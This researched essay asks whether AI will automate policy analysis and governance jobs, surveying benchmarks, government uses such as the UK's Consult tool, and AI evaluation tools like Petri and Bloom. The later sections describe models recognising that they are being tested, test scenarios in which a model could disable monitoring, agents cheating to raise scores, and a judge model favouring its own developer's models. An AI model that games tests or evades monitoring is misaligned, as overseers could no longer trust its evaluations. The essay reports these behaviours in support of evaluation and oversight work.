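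Usage data can understate exposure, because it records only what people have chosen, or been allowed, to do with AI. If a senator's office forbids staff to paste draft bills into a chatbot, measured usage for that task will be zero however good the model is. Public bodies tend to adopt new tools slowly, which would make their work look less exposed than it is. A change in office policy could close that gap without any improvement in the models.

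### What high exposure means for premise 2

Policy analysts' high exposure counts against the broadest version of premise 2, that all governance work is harder for AI than research. People already use AI, often successfully, to interpret legislation, summarise evidence and draft papers. These measures give little support for leaving alignment research for a junior analyst's job in the hope of avoiding automation.

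High exposure doesn't show that AI will automate a policy analyst's job. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and the Bureau's categories don't either. Demand for exposed workers can also grow, as it did for radiologists. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects employment of computer and information research scientists to rise by nearly 22% between 2025 and 2035. A policy analyst who can check ten bills in the time it used to take to check one might likewise be worth hiring, if employers want that many bills checked.

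Premise 2 also implies that AI will take over one kind of work before the other, and the exposure scores can't settle which comes first. Political scientists rank slightly above data scientists in Copilot's records, programmers rank highest in Claude's, and the order of my hypothetical aide and researcher reverses when the weight on software changes. None of the measures isolates alignment research or separates its scorable experiments from its conceptual arguments. There is almost no data on elected decision-makers, so premise 2 could still be true of them.

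I think exposure scores are enough to shift the burden of proof for analysis and drafting. Anyone who claims that people will keep doing those tasks needs a reason other than that they happen in politics. Blind comparisons of policy memos written by models and by experienced analysts would be better evidence than another exposure score.

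## How well language models do policy analysis and strategy research

A policy analyst frames a problem, gathers evidence, compares options, predicts how people will react to each one, and advises someone who has to choose. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* notes that the 1854 Northcote-Trevelyan Report, in effect the founding document of the British civil service, made giving advice one of the main roles of permanent officials.

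Researchers have tested language models on most of these steps. They have tested framing the least, because they usually choose the problem themselves and give the model a finished question.

### Briefing notes in the days of GPT-2

In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo (2024) tested whether a language model could write a useful briefing note, which summarizes a problem for a senior official and recommends what to do. They compared notes written by the model, notes written by people, and notes drafted by the model and edited by people. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded all three kinds with a rubric, and only one panel knew that a language model had been involved.

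The model could not write a useful note on its own, though the panels' comments suggested that its drafts might help human analysts. This result is now mostly out of date, because the experiment goes back to a master's thesis, Safaei's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (2021), which lists GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, among its keywords. Safaei and Longo expected machine-written notes to improve, especially if models could draw on earlier briefings.

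The study's design has held up better than its result. The judges had worked with such documents throughout their careers, half the panels didn't know that a machine was involved, and the judges graded human-written notes the same way. Newer benchmarks are far larger, but they don't combine these three features.

### Reading and applying a policy

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 21,000 questions about American and Chinese policy. The questions test memory (such as the date of a document), understanding (such as whose interests a policy serves), and the ability to apply a policy to a case or a calculation. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 66%, with about 61% on memory and 74% on application. Most of the other models also did better on application than on memory.

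The models' weak memory scores matter little for real work, because a model with access to the documents can look up the date of a rule, as an analyst would. But questions about dates and articles make up more than a third of the benchmark, while decisions in realistic scenarios, which are much closer to the job, make up about 1%. The models also did relatively badly on the ideas behind a policy and on how institutions work, where looking up a date would not help.

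The human comparison group was 12 university students with no policy expertise, so the scores can't show how models compare with analysts. All 11 models also date from 2025 or earlier. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice and true-or-false questions leave out much of the ambiguity and value judgement in real policy analysis.

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) required written answers instead. Models had to find and explain a clause, propose a solution to a problem, or judge whether something complied with a policy. DeepSeek-R1 came first again, with 77% of its answers judged correct by another language model. Judging compliance was the hardest task on average. Proposing a solution is less demanding than it sounds. One such question asks what a law requires technology companies to do to popularise science, and the correct answer more or less repeats Article 23 of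 that law.

Training on the benchmark's own questions raised one small model's score from about 53% to 96%. But Yang and colleagues wrote several questions about each document and then split the questions at random between training and testing, so the model had probably trained on many of the documents in the test. When Bao and colleagues kept all the questions about a document on the same side of the split, training raised a similarly sized model's score on understanding by less than 1.5 percentage points. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the contrast is a good reason to doubt that the 96% reflects skill at policy work.

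### Gathering evidence and comparing proposals

Other researchers have built tools for particular steps in policy research and tried them on real material. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, 2026) tested a tool that reads online discussions and sorts quotations into themes. Eleven experienced policy researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes on one topic with the tool and the same time on another topic using their own methods without AI. On average, they found about two more themes with the tool.

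A longer list of themes doesn't make a better study, and the researchers gave the quality of the data their lowest rating. They wanted to know the race, gender and location of the people behind the posts, which Reddit doesn't reveal. The tool cost under $1,000, while participants estimated that listening sessions and surveys cost $4,000 to $80,000. But one participant estimated that gathering public opinion makes up about 10% of the policy research process, and if that is typical, even a tool that did it instantly would leave about 90% of the work.

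Liu and colleagues then used the tool to find out what Americans think about AI's effect on the economy. They ran it on almost 5.5 million Reddit entries and, separately, on 1,058 interviews conducted by a chatbot. Each source produced 16 of the 22 themes the team had found by hand in six reports from organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center. The interviews missed mental health at work and the fairness of AI hiring tools because a polling expert had designed them without questions on either, and the chatbot kept to its guide. The model sorted the answers competently, but the expert's choice of questions had limited what it could find.

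Comparing options is harder to automate, because it requires a view of what matters. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer that measures how much an AI policy concerns each of five aims, including antitrust, national security and safety. The scorer splits a document into 200-word pieces, compares each piece with 31 written criteria, and keeps the closest match for each criterion. The team also asked six commercial models to score the same policies using these criteria.

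The results differed widely. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the purpose-built scorer gave 50 out of 100 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. Carvão and colleagues prefer the purpose-built scorer's more even scores for formal comparison because those scores reflect the law's secondary provisions, but they don't claim their method is better in general. There is no correct answer to check either set of scores against.

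A high score also means only that a document covers a topic. The scorer doesn't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption, so a bill abolishing safety audits could score much like a bill introducing them. The scores are good enough for sorting documents by subject, as the team did with 883 of them, but they don't help a senator choose between two audit bills.

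### Predicting votes and reactions

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can predict a policy's effects. The researchers collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy instruments, and people annotated 679 cases with the groups involved, their actions and the effects on them. For policies from 2024 onwards, models received a record of events before the decision and had to predict whether the policy would pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each one.

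| Prediction | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it passes | Rule based only on the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| Whether it passes | Model with the bill | 0.80 |
| Whether it passes | Model with the bill and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Which groups it affects | Model without extra training | 0.39 |
| Which groups it affects | Small model trained on past cases | 0.62 |
| Whether it helps or harms them | Model without extra training | 0.77 |

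The scores for predicting passage are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct predictions for policies that pass and the share for those that fail. This matters because almost all bills fail. Of 558 AI bills in the last six US Congresses, 14 have become law. Someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 97% of the time so far, but would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

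By this measure, the model was barely better than a rule based only on where the bill comes from. When given only the bill, the model did worse than the rule. Information about earlier events helped, presumably because those events show whether the politics are favourable.

The other scores are F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and omissions. If a policy affects ten groups and a model names ten, of which four are right, it scores 0.4. An untrained model scored about the same. This is a serious weakness for planning a campaign, because campaigners need to know early which industries will oppose a bill.

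All these numbers may be out of date. To keep the outcomes out of the model's training data, Le and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-3.5 whose data end in September 2021. A current model would probably reason better, but its training data might include the outcomes. Even with the old model, they could not run a fully clean test of passage because only three of the suitable cases were failures.

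Le and colleagues also had separate AI agents play the stakeholders. The agents predicted help and harm worse than one model that considered every stakeholder at once. They scored 0.65 when working alone and 0.70 after three rounds of messages, while the single model scored 0.77. The agents' alliances also depended on their instructions. None of their 77 coalitions crossed the divide between the United States and China, but when the researchers told agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 did. An analyst who used such a simulation to predict reactions could mistake the assumptions in the prompt for findings.

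### Good scores and good advice

One objection to all these benchmarks is that they reward text that sounds right, and there is some evidence for this. On POLIS-Bench, a small Llama model's answers were closer in wording and content to the reference answers than any other model's, but only 40% of them were correct, the lowest share of any model. Yang and colleagues found this by adding a second measure, accuracy. However, a language model judges accuracy by checking whether an answer agrees with the reference, not whether the advice would work. Turobov (2025) warns in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* that this sort of mismatch between testing and use gives policymakers a false sense of AI's competence in politics.

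The objection doesn't apply to forecasting contests, because forecasts are scored against what actually happens. In 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (February 2026) applies the same kind of test to business strategy, using a prediction tournament on technology ventures. Allen and McDonald's work tests decisions instead of forecasts, using Back Bay Battery, a business simulation in which a player makes choices and then sees the consequences. But a simulation's designers set the rules that determine which choices succeed, and nobody has equivalent rules for a legislature.

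A model can forecast perfectly and still give bad advice, and a contest that scores only forecasts would not reveal the problem. Suppose a governor signs 60% of the bills whose sponsors have dropped an audit requirement and 80% of the bills whose sponsors have kept it. A model that had learned both figures might recommend keeping the requirement. But if sponsors drop it mainly when a bill is already in trouble, those bills might have had only a 40% chance of being signed with the requirement, in which case dropping it was the right decision.

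Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Laboratories to Language Models* notes that a well-designed randomised trial accounts even for alternative explanations that the experimenters never thought of. An advocacy group could use such a trial to compare models with analysts, by randomising which offices receive a model's briefing and which receive an analyst's, then counting the replies. But it can't randomise which bills contain an audit requirement, and good strategic advice is most valuable for decisions of that size.

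### Knowledge that stays inside institutions

Another objection is that good analysis depends on things nobody has written down. In *Siri Humphrey*, Armstrong, Beretta and colleagues considered whether an AI could replace policy analysts and answer leaders' questions directly. They saw a core limitation, which is that policy analysis involves human interaction between a decision-maker and an adviser as well as summarising evidence. For instance, a minister who asks for three options may already have ruled one out, and an adviser who has worked with her for years may know which.

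The evidence from GPS-Bench partly supports them. Le and colleagues say that public records capture lobbying, lawsuits and statements better than private negotiation. In one case, the agents simulating Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed partnering with the other to supply computing power for the NAIRR pilot, a US research programme. Both companies contributed, but as two of six that made parallel commitments to the government. The simulation identified the right participants but missed the role of the institution that had brought them together.

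The experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed made a related point about legislation. They said that a policy's effects depend on funding, enforcement and years of implementation, so a tool that reads only the text misses some of what determines them. A model could read some of the missing information in budgets and inspection reports, but it is harder to find out what an agency's staff will quietly decline to enforce.

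Still, this objection applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. Someone who knows what the minister rejected last year can tell a model in a paragraph, and the model can then write the options paper. A new analyst at a think tank doesn't have that knowledge either, and may never meet the minister. The objection is therefore a better argument for keeping an experienced adviser than for keeping the analysts under them. UNSW's *The Future of Generative AI in Policy Work* (2025) is consistent with this. It reports that senior public servants disagree about how much AI can do but widely agree that its use in policy work needs adequate human oversight. Such oversight requires people who know enough to notice when the analysis is wrong.

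### Scoring the human analysts

Defenders of AI can reply that hardly anyone scores human analysts. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that many policy debates go unresolved, such as the one among military and intelligence analysts over whether China is likely to invade Taiwan by 2028. In practice, an office often judges a memo by whether it reads well and persuades the person who asked for it, the same standard critics object to when it is used to benchmark models.

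The reply is fair, since an employer who rejects a model because nobody has shown that its advice works should ask for the same evidence about people. But the lack of evidence that analysts give good advice doesn't show that models do as well. The shared blind spots that worried Bowkis and colleagues in alignment research are a concern here too, because ten offices that consult the same model may all get the same bad advice.

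Comparing people with models on forecasting, at least, would be easy. Le and colleagues have stored 68 dated predictions about measures still pending, to score after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. Lobbyists and legislative staff could forecast the same measures before then. If they did no better than a model whose training data ends in 2021, it would be hard to argue that predicting votes requires an insider.

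## Language models at work inside governments

Officials in several countries already use language models for parts of policy work. Usually the model analyses or drafts and a person makes the decision. The few AI "ministers" and candidates go further, but the dispute over them is about legitimacy. How much work is left for people depends largely on how carefully someone checks the output. One British consultation used 125 reviewers, while an American grants agency did almost no checking.

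### Sorting responses from the public

The British government holds around 600 public consultations a year on planned policies, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Officials normally read a sample, agree on a list of common themes, then read every response and tag it with the themes it mentions. The Incubator, a team of engineers inside government, built a tool called Consult to do most of this work.

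Consult goes through all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes. The policy team adds, edits or removes themes until it is satisfied. A language model then tags every response, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them open the original text. The tool makes no policy decisions, according to *Consult*, its official record from the technology department (DSIT).

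The first live test of Consult was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. As a precaution, staff also read all 2,000 responses, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). A later review of the water industry drew more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The review's independent commission wrote the recommendations, and ministers decided to abolish the regulator, Ofwat.

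The most detailed test used a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any they disagreed with. In the first phase, two people separately checked the same 17,000 responses, and in the second, one person checked each of another 70,738. The table gives F1 scores, the measure that GPS-Bench used for stakeholders. If Consult ticks themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, the score is 0.8.

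| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | No comparison |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first phase | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second phase | 0.86 | No comparison |

The Incubator for AI concludes from the main disability result that Consult's tagging is at least as good as a human process. This doesn't follow, because both reviewers started from Consult's tags. Reviewers in the second phase left 73% of responses unchanged. Two reviewers who each did that independently would both leave a response unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Two reviewers will therefore tend to agree with Consult more than with each other, even if Consult is no better than they are. A fairer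 test would have some reviewers tag responses without seeing Consult's tags.

The results for campaign responses, which people submitted through a third-party website, are another reason for caution. Consult scored slightly below the human reviewers in the first phase, but its score almost doubled in the second. Revised themes may explain some of the increase, but a change this large suggests that the score also depends on how the reviewers work.

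Still, officials mostly want to know which themes are common, and Consult's errors seem to matter little for that purpose. The reviewers' corrections to the main disability responses moved themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places.

In a May 2025 press release, the UK government estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis a year, which cost £20 million in staff time. At 220 working days a year, that is the work of about 340 people. The transport department has its own tool, and the UK government's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. Highways Magazine quotes a figure of 15,000 hours saved so far, but this assumes that people would otherwise have rigorously analysed every response by hand, which a department short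 of staff might never have done.

The water review's team also read stakeholders' responses in detail themselves. If other departments do the same, people will still read an AI safety group's submission, and the work most exposed to automation will be tagging thousands of comments from the public.

### Briefings, rules and laws

British officials have also used models for everyday writing. At its peak, Redbox, a government tool that summarised documents and drafted briefing notes, had 5,330 users. The government stopped developing it once technology companies began to include similar tools in software that departments already used. A trial of one of these, Microsoft Copilot, suggested that it would save each official two weeks a year, which is useful but still leaves officials to do most of the job.

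American officials have proposed handing over far more work to language models. In December 2025, a presenter at the US Department of Transportation told more than 100 staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. According to ProPublica, which saw records of the plan and interviewed six staff members, the presenter typed in keywords for a topic suggested by the audience. Gemini then produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One person recalled that the text of the rule itself was missing.

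The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said getting the draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. Staff would check it, which one employee took to mean that their job would be proofreading. By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it marketing.

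A rule drafted quickly with AI still has to go through public comment and may be challenged in court. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Jordan Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, explains that courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. He thinks the law could require about as much human oversight of an AI-drafted rule as of any other, though courts haven't yet tested this argument. If he is right, checking the draft would take up most of the 80% to 90% that AI saves.

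DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, pitched a tool called SweetREX to the US housing department in the summer of 2025. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a process in which a model would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each housing regulation, lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would decide. But the instructions made deletion the default and asked anyone who disagreed to record their reasons, so keeping a rule would take more work than deleting it.

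According to the pitch, SweetREX could also cut the time to review 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. Thirty-six hours would allow one person 1.3 seconds per comment, while Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds just to check tags. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the assumptions were "wildly incorrect". It isn't clear whether the housing department changed any rule because of the tool.

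More recent use looks closer to the British kind. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, several US agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, are using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments.

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The 36-member council passed it unanimously, and he revealed ChatGPT's role only after it had become law. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent. The ordinance was short and dealt with a simple problem, so it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a bill like SB-53, where most of the difficulty lay in finding words that opposing groups would accept.

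The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*, will use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system is supposed to track the effects of laws and recommend changes. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports a forecast, made at the launch, that it will speed up legislation by as much as 70%, including research, drafting and enactment. The AI recommends and drafts laws, but the country's rulers still enact them. The law firm BSA Law also interprets the plan as keeping people in charge, in *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025).

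### What happened when nobody checked

South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of the 67 academic papers it cited did not exist. *A government used AI to write its AI regulations* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that the communications minister said someone had probably included AI-generated references without verifying them. The minister promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

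iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* calls this the first time a government has formally withdrawn a document over AI fabrications, and lists several similar errors. In one report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, for example, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. Finding out whether a paper exists takes about a minute. An office that skips this check probably isn't doing harder ones, such as asking whether a real paper supports the claim.

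In the worst American case, in 2025, two DOGE staffers at the National Endowment for the Humanities gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of research and culture grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT flagged a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted all of ChatGPT's answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

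In May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but the court held that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. ChatGPT's answers had in effect determined what was cancelled, though officials formally made every decision.

### What the CRAFT principles leave to people

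*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) sets out a more deliberate division of work between models and people. It treats policymaking as a way of processing information, with four functions, and the table shows how it divides each one. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

| Function | What a model can do | What people should do |
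|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Search more text than a team could read | Judge whether sources are reliable, and look elsewhere for groups the model under-represents |
| Interpreting | Compare and analyse large amounts of material | Verify the results against original sources, with specialists where needed |
| Synthesising | Find patterns across documents, produce a first overview, challenge people's own readings | Question the overview and look for missing perspectives |
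| Drafting | Write first drafts, restructure unclear text, adapt it for different readers | Answer for the text and disclose the model's part in it |

Fourie and colleagues think models are perhaps most capable at drafting. They want people to control how a model is used in all four functions, and they want a named person to answer for each decision it contributes to. They also recommend more disclosure as the model's role grows from correcting grammar to supplying substance. They disclosed that a model had written the first draft of their summary table.

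The principles are advice about responsible use, and nobody has tested whether departments that follow them make better policy. They also don't specify how many people are needed for the work left to humans. One named official can answer for a document that ten analysts used to write. But the principle of control requires an institution to stay able to do the work without the model. It therefore has to keep analysts who still do the work themselves, partly because people who rely on a model may lose their skills. A department trying to save money may find this principle the easiest to drop.

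*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies should produce no more AI-written text than their staff can properly review, and should not use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant case would mean repeating the research. On this view, an agency that wants more rules will need more reviewers, at least until it has an easier way to establish that the model is reliable.

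Skerry (2026), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all, even under supervision.

### Why governments adopt AI slowly

Todd expects governments to adopt AI slowly, and some evidence supports this. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has since sped up but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. Four obstacles explain much of the delay, and some will probably last longer than others.

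Procurement is the most familiar obstacle. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* blames slow adoption on the need for several levels of approval, a purchasing process and staff training. Procurement is less of an obstacle when AI comes with software that a government already buys, as it did for the British officials who had used Redbox. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, warns that quick commercial contracts often lack thorough transparency checks, while the law on rulemaking requires transparency.

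Security is harder to deal with. An official can't paste classified material into a public chatbot, and even an unclassified draft may be sensitive. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Copilot in March 2024 over fears that it would leak data, then announced in September 2025 that it would give them access. That eighteen-month delay is long given how fast AI changes, but short compared with a career. Systems for classified work will probably take longer, because they must run on separate networks.

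Records law makes officials cautious because a careless prompt can become public. The SweetREX slides came out through freedom of information requests, and the prompts about humanities grants through court proceedings. Agencies also have to be able to reconstruct how they reached a decision. Newhouse (2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Software that saves every prompt would solve the storage problem but give opponents more material to use in court.

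Liability is likely to be the longest-lasting barrier to automation. Hague, Roisman and colleagues write in *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* that US agencies still lack sufficiently comprehensive strategies and guardrails for AI. The ruling on the humanities grants makes an agency responsible for whatever it adopts from a model, however good the model becomes. But better models would make fewer serious errors, and an agency that trusts its model may use one reviewer where it used to have five.

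### Whether the lag protects governance work

Slow adoption in government only partly protects someone choosing a career in governance. Think tanks and advocacy groups, which employ many of the people who go into AI governance, can subscribe to the latest model today. Slow adoption also doesn't prevent job cuts made for other reasons. ProPublica reports that the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Ascher expects that the next administration will have a lot of work and fewer people to do it, making AI more attractive.

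The lag could also end suddenly. Vaintrob warns that a crisis could push the government to adopt advanced AI in a rush. Jobs that slow approvals had protected would then disappear all at once, and agencies would have little practice at checking a model's work.

Vaintrob's main worry is that the government will struggle to keep up if AI companies use their best models for legal and technical work while their regulator does without. For example, a developer could use AI to produce a 300-page argument in a day that its new model falls outside a safety rule, while a three-person team without AI might need a month to find the weak point. She argues that a widening gap would leave the government unable to respond to existential dangers from AI and would threaten the legitimacy of democratic institutions.

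Faster adoption also has dangers. A critical commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* suggests that government could become dependent on AI systems. Dependence would be a particular problem for AI regulators, who might use a company's model to judge that company's arguments. They could reduce this risk by choosing their own models and infrastructure, as the CRAFT principles recommend, but that means more procurement and more delay. South Africa's withdrawn policy and the cancelled grants also show that an agency can be worse off with AI than without it if nobody checks the results.

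Those failures are a reason to have enough reviewers when adopting AI, but a weak reason to avoid it. The regulator will receive the 300 pages whether or not it has a model to help read them. So the lag probably protects some public-sector jobs for a few years, but it also weakens the agencies that provide them.

This supports premise 4, that an extra person in governance does enough good, more than it supports premise 2. A capable analyst is worth more to a regulator that is short of staff and tools. But that analyst might do the most good by getting a well-tested model approved, along with a procedure for checking it, which would remove much of the protection that slow adoption had given the job.

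## Automating evaluations, compute accounting and standards drafting

A regulator's technical staff do much the same work as alignment researchers. They write code, run models and analyse the results. If AI takes over this work in a company's laboratory, it could do the same in a regulator's office once the regulator is allowed to use it. The governance jobs that engineers can enter most easily may therefore be automated at roughly the same time as the research jobs they would be leaving.

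*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The open problems it lists include testing systems reliably, verifying developers' claims about them, and preventing the theft of models. The field differs from alignment research in its purpose, which is to give the people who make and enforce rules better information and tools. A test for deception could serve either field without any change to its code.

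### Tests that models write, run and grade

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Building and running one by hand means inventing a scenario, setting up fake files and tools, running the model many times and reading the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that uses other models to do most of this work.

To test a model with Petri, a researcher first writes a "seed", a few sentences describing a situation. In one example, the model under test reviews patients' cases for a hospital and finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The model also has the means to disable the administrators' monitoring. A second model, the auditor, writes the memo, plays the hospital administrator and makes up the output of any tools. If the tested model refuses to do something, the auditor can rewind the conversation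 and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user. One experiment that had taken more than an afternoon to build by hand took about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri.

People still had to supply ideas for scenarios, because models were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. Two months later, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) automated much of that step. Bloom needs only a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy. One agent works out what to look for and writes the scenarios, another acts them out with the tested model, and a judge model scores the results. The team took a few days to produce tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models. People still chose the behaviours and checked samples to see whether the tests captured them.

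In 2026 Anthropic built Bloom into Petri's third version and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. So at least one government body already relies on models to do part of its evaluation work.

### Agreement with human graders

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge by scoring 40 transcripts themselves. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same ordering and about 0 means unrelated orderings. The team also created ten altered models by secretly instructing each to behave in a different odd way. Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of them from the ordinary versions. The exception was a model told to promote itself, because the ordinary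 version promoted itself about as often.

These results are good enough for a tool that picks out transcripts for people to read. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the human graders had built the tool and refined the judge's instructions by studying those Claude models' mistakes. In early experiments with Petri, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, and a company facing a penalty would have good reason to challenge a grade that depended on which model gave it.

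Agreement with people also can't reveal mistakes that people make too, which was Bowkis and colleagues' worry about training on human approval.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so even a perfect judge could grade it too highly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that two changes together cut the rate at which Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47.3%. The team rewrote the seeds to be more plausible and added a model that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting.

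Models therefore still recognized the tests about half as often as before, counting only cases where a model said in its reasoning that it was being tested. The greater realism also led some models to overlook the temptations that the auditor had hidden among ordinary material, so those runs provided little evidence of how the models would have responded to them.

Audits are more realistic when the auditor has material from real deployments. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The audits' "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs audits inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. An outside evaluator can do this easily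 for a public product, but for a system that a company uses only internally, the evaluator would need the company's permission or a legal right to demand access.

Models can also cheat by pursuing the score without doing the task, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents did. Another model can search transcripts for cheating, but someone then has to measure how much it misses. Evaluators may spend less time running tests and more time checking whether the tests work, which is closer to the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly.

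### The arithmetic of training compute

Compute accounting means working out how much computation went into training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

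6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This total is 3.6 times the EU threshold. The calculation is trivial to automate, and a language model could also find the two inputs in a developer's technical documents. It would have to account for some exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts design, for example, each token uses only some of the parameters. If each token used 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, well under the threshold. The Act's total also includes the computation spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning, and these have to be added separately.

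### Access to truthful records

Verifying the inputs is much harder. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reported 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

An inspector might catch this by looking at the hardware. Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity. The real training run would take about 65 days, and the reported one about 17. But the developer could say that the chips spent the other 48 days on a different model. Reuel and colleagues' list of the field's open problems includes both classifying what chips are being used for and verifying it. AI might help engineers solve these problems, but an inspector would still need someone's permission, or a law, to put a monitoring device in a data centre.

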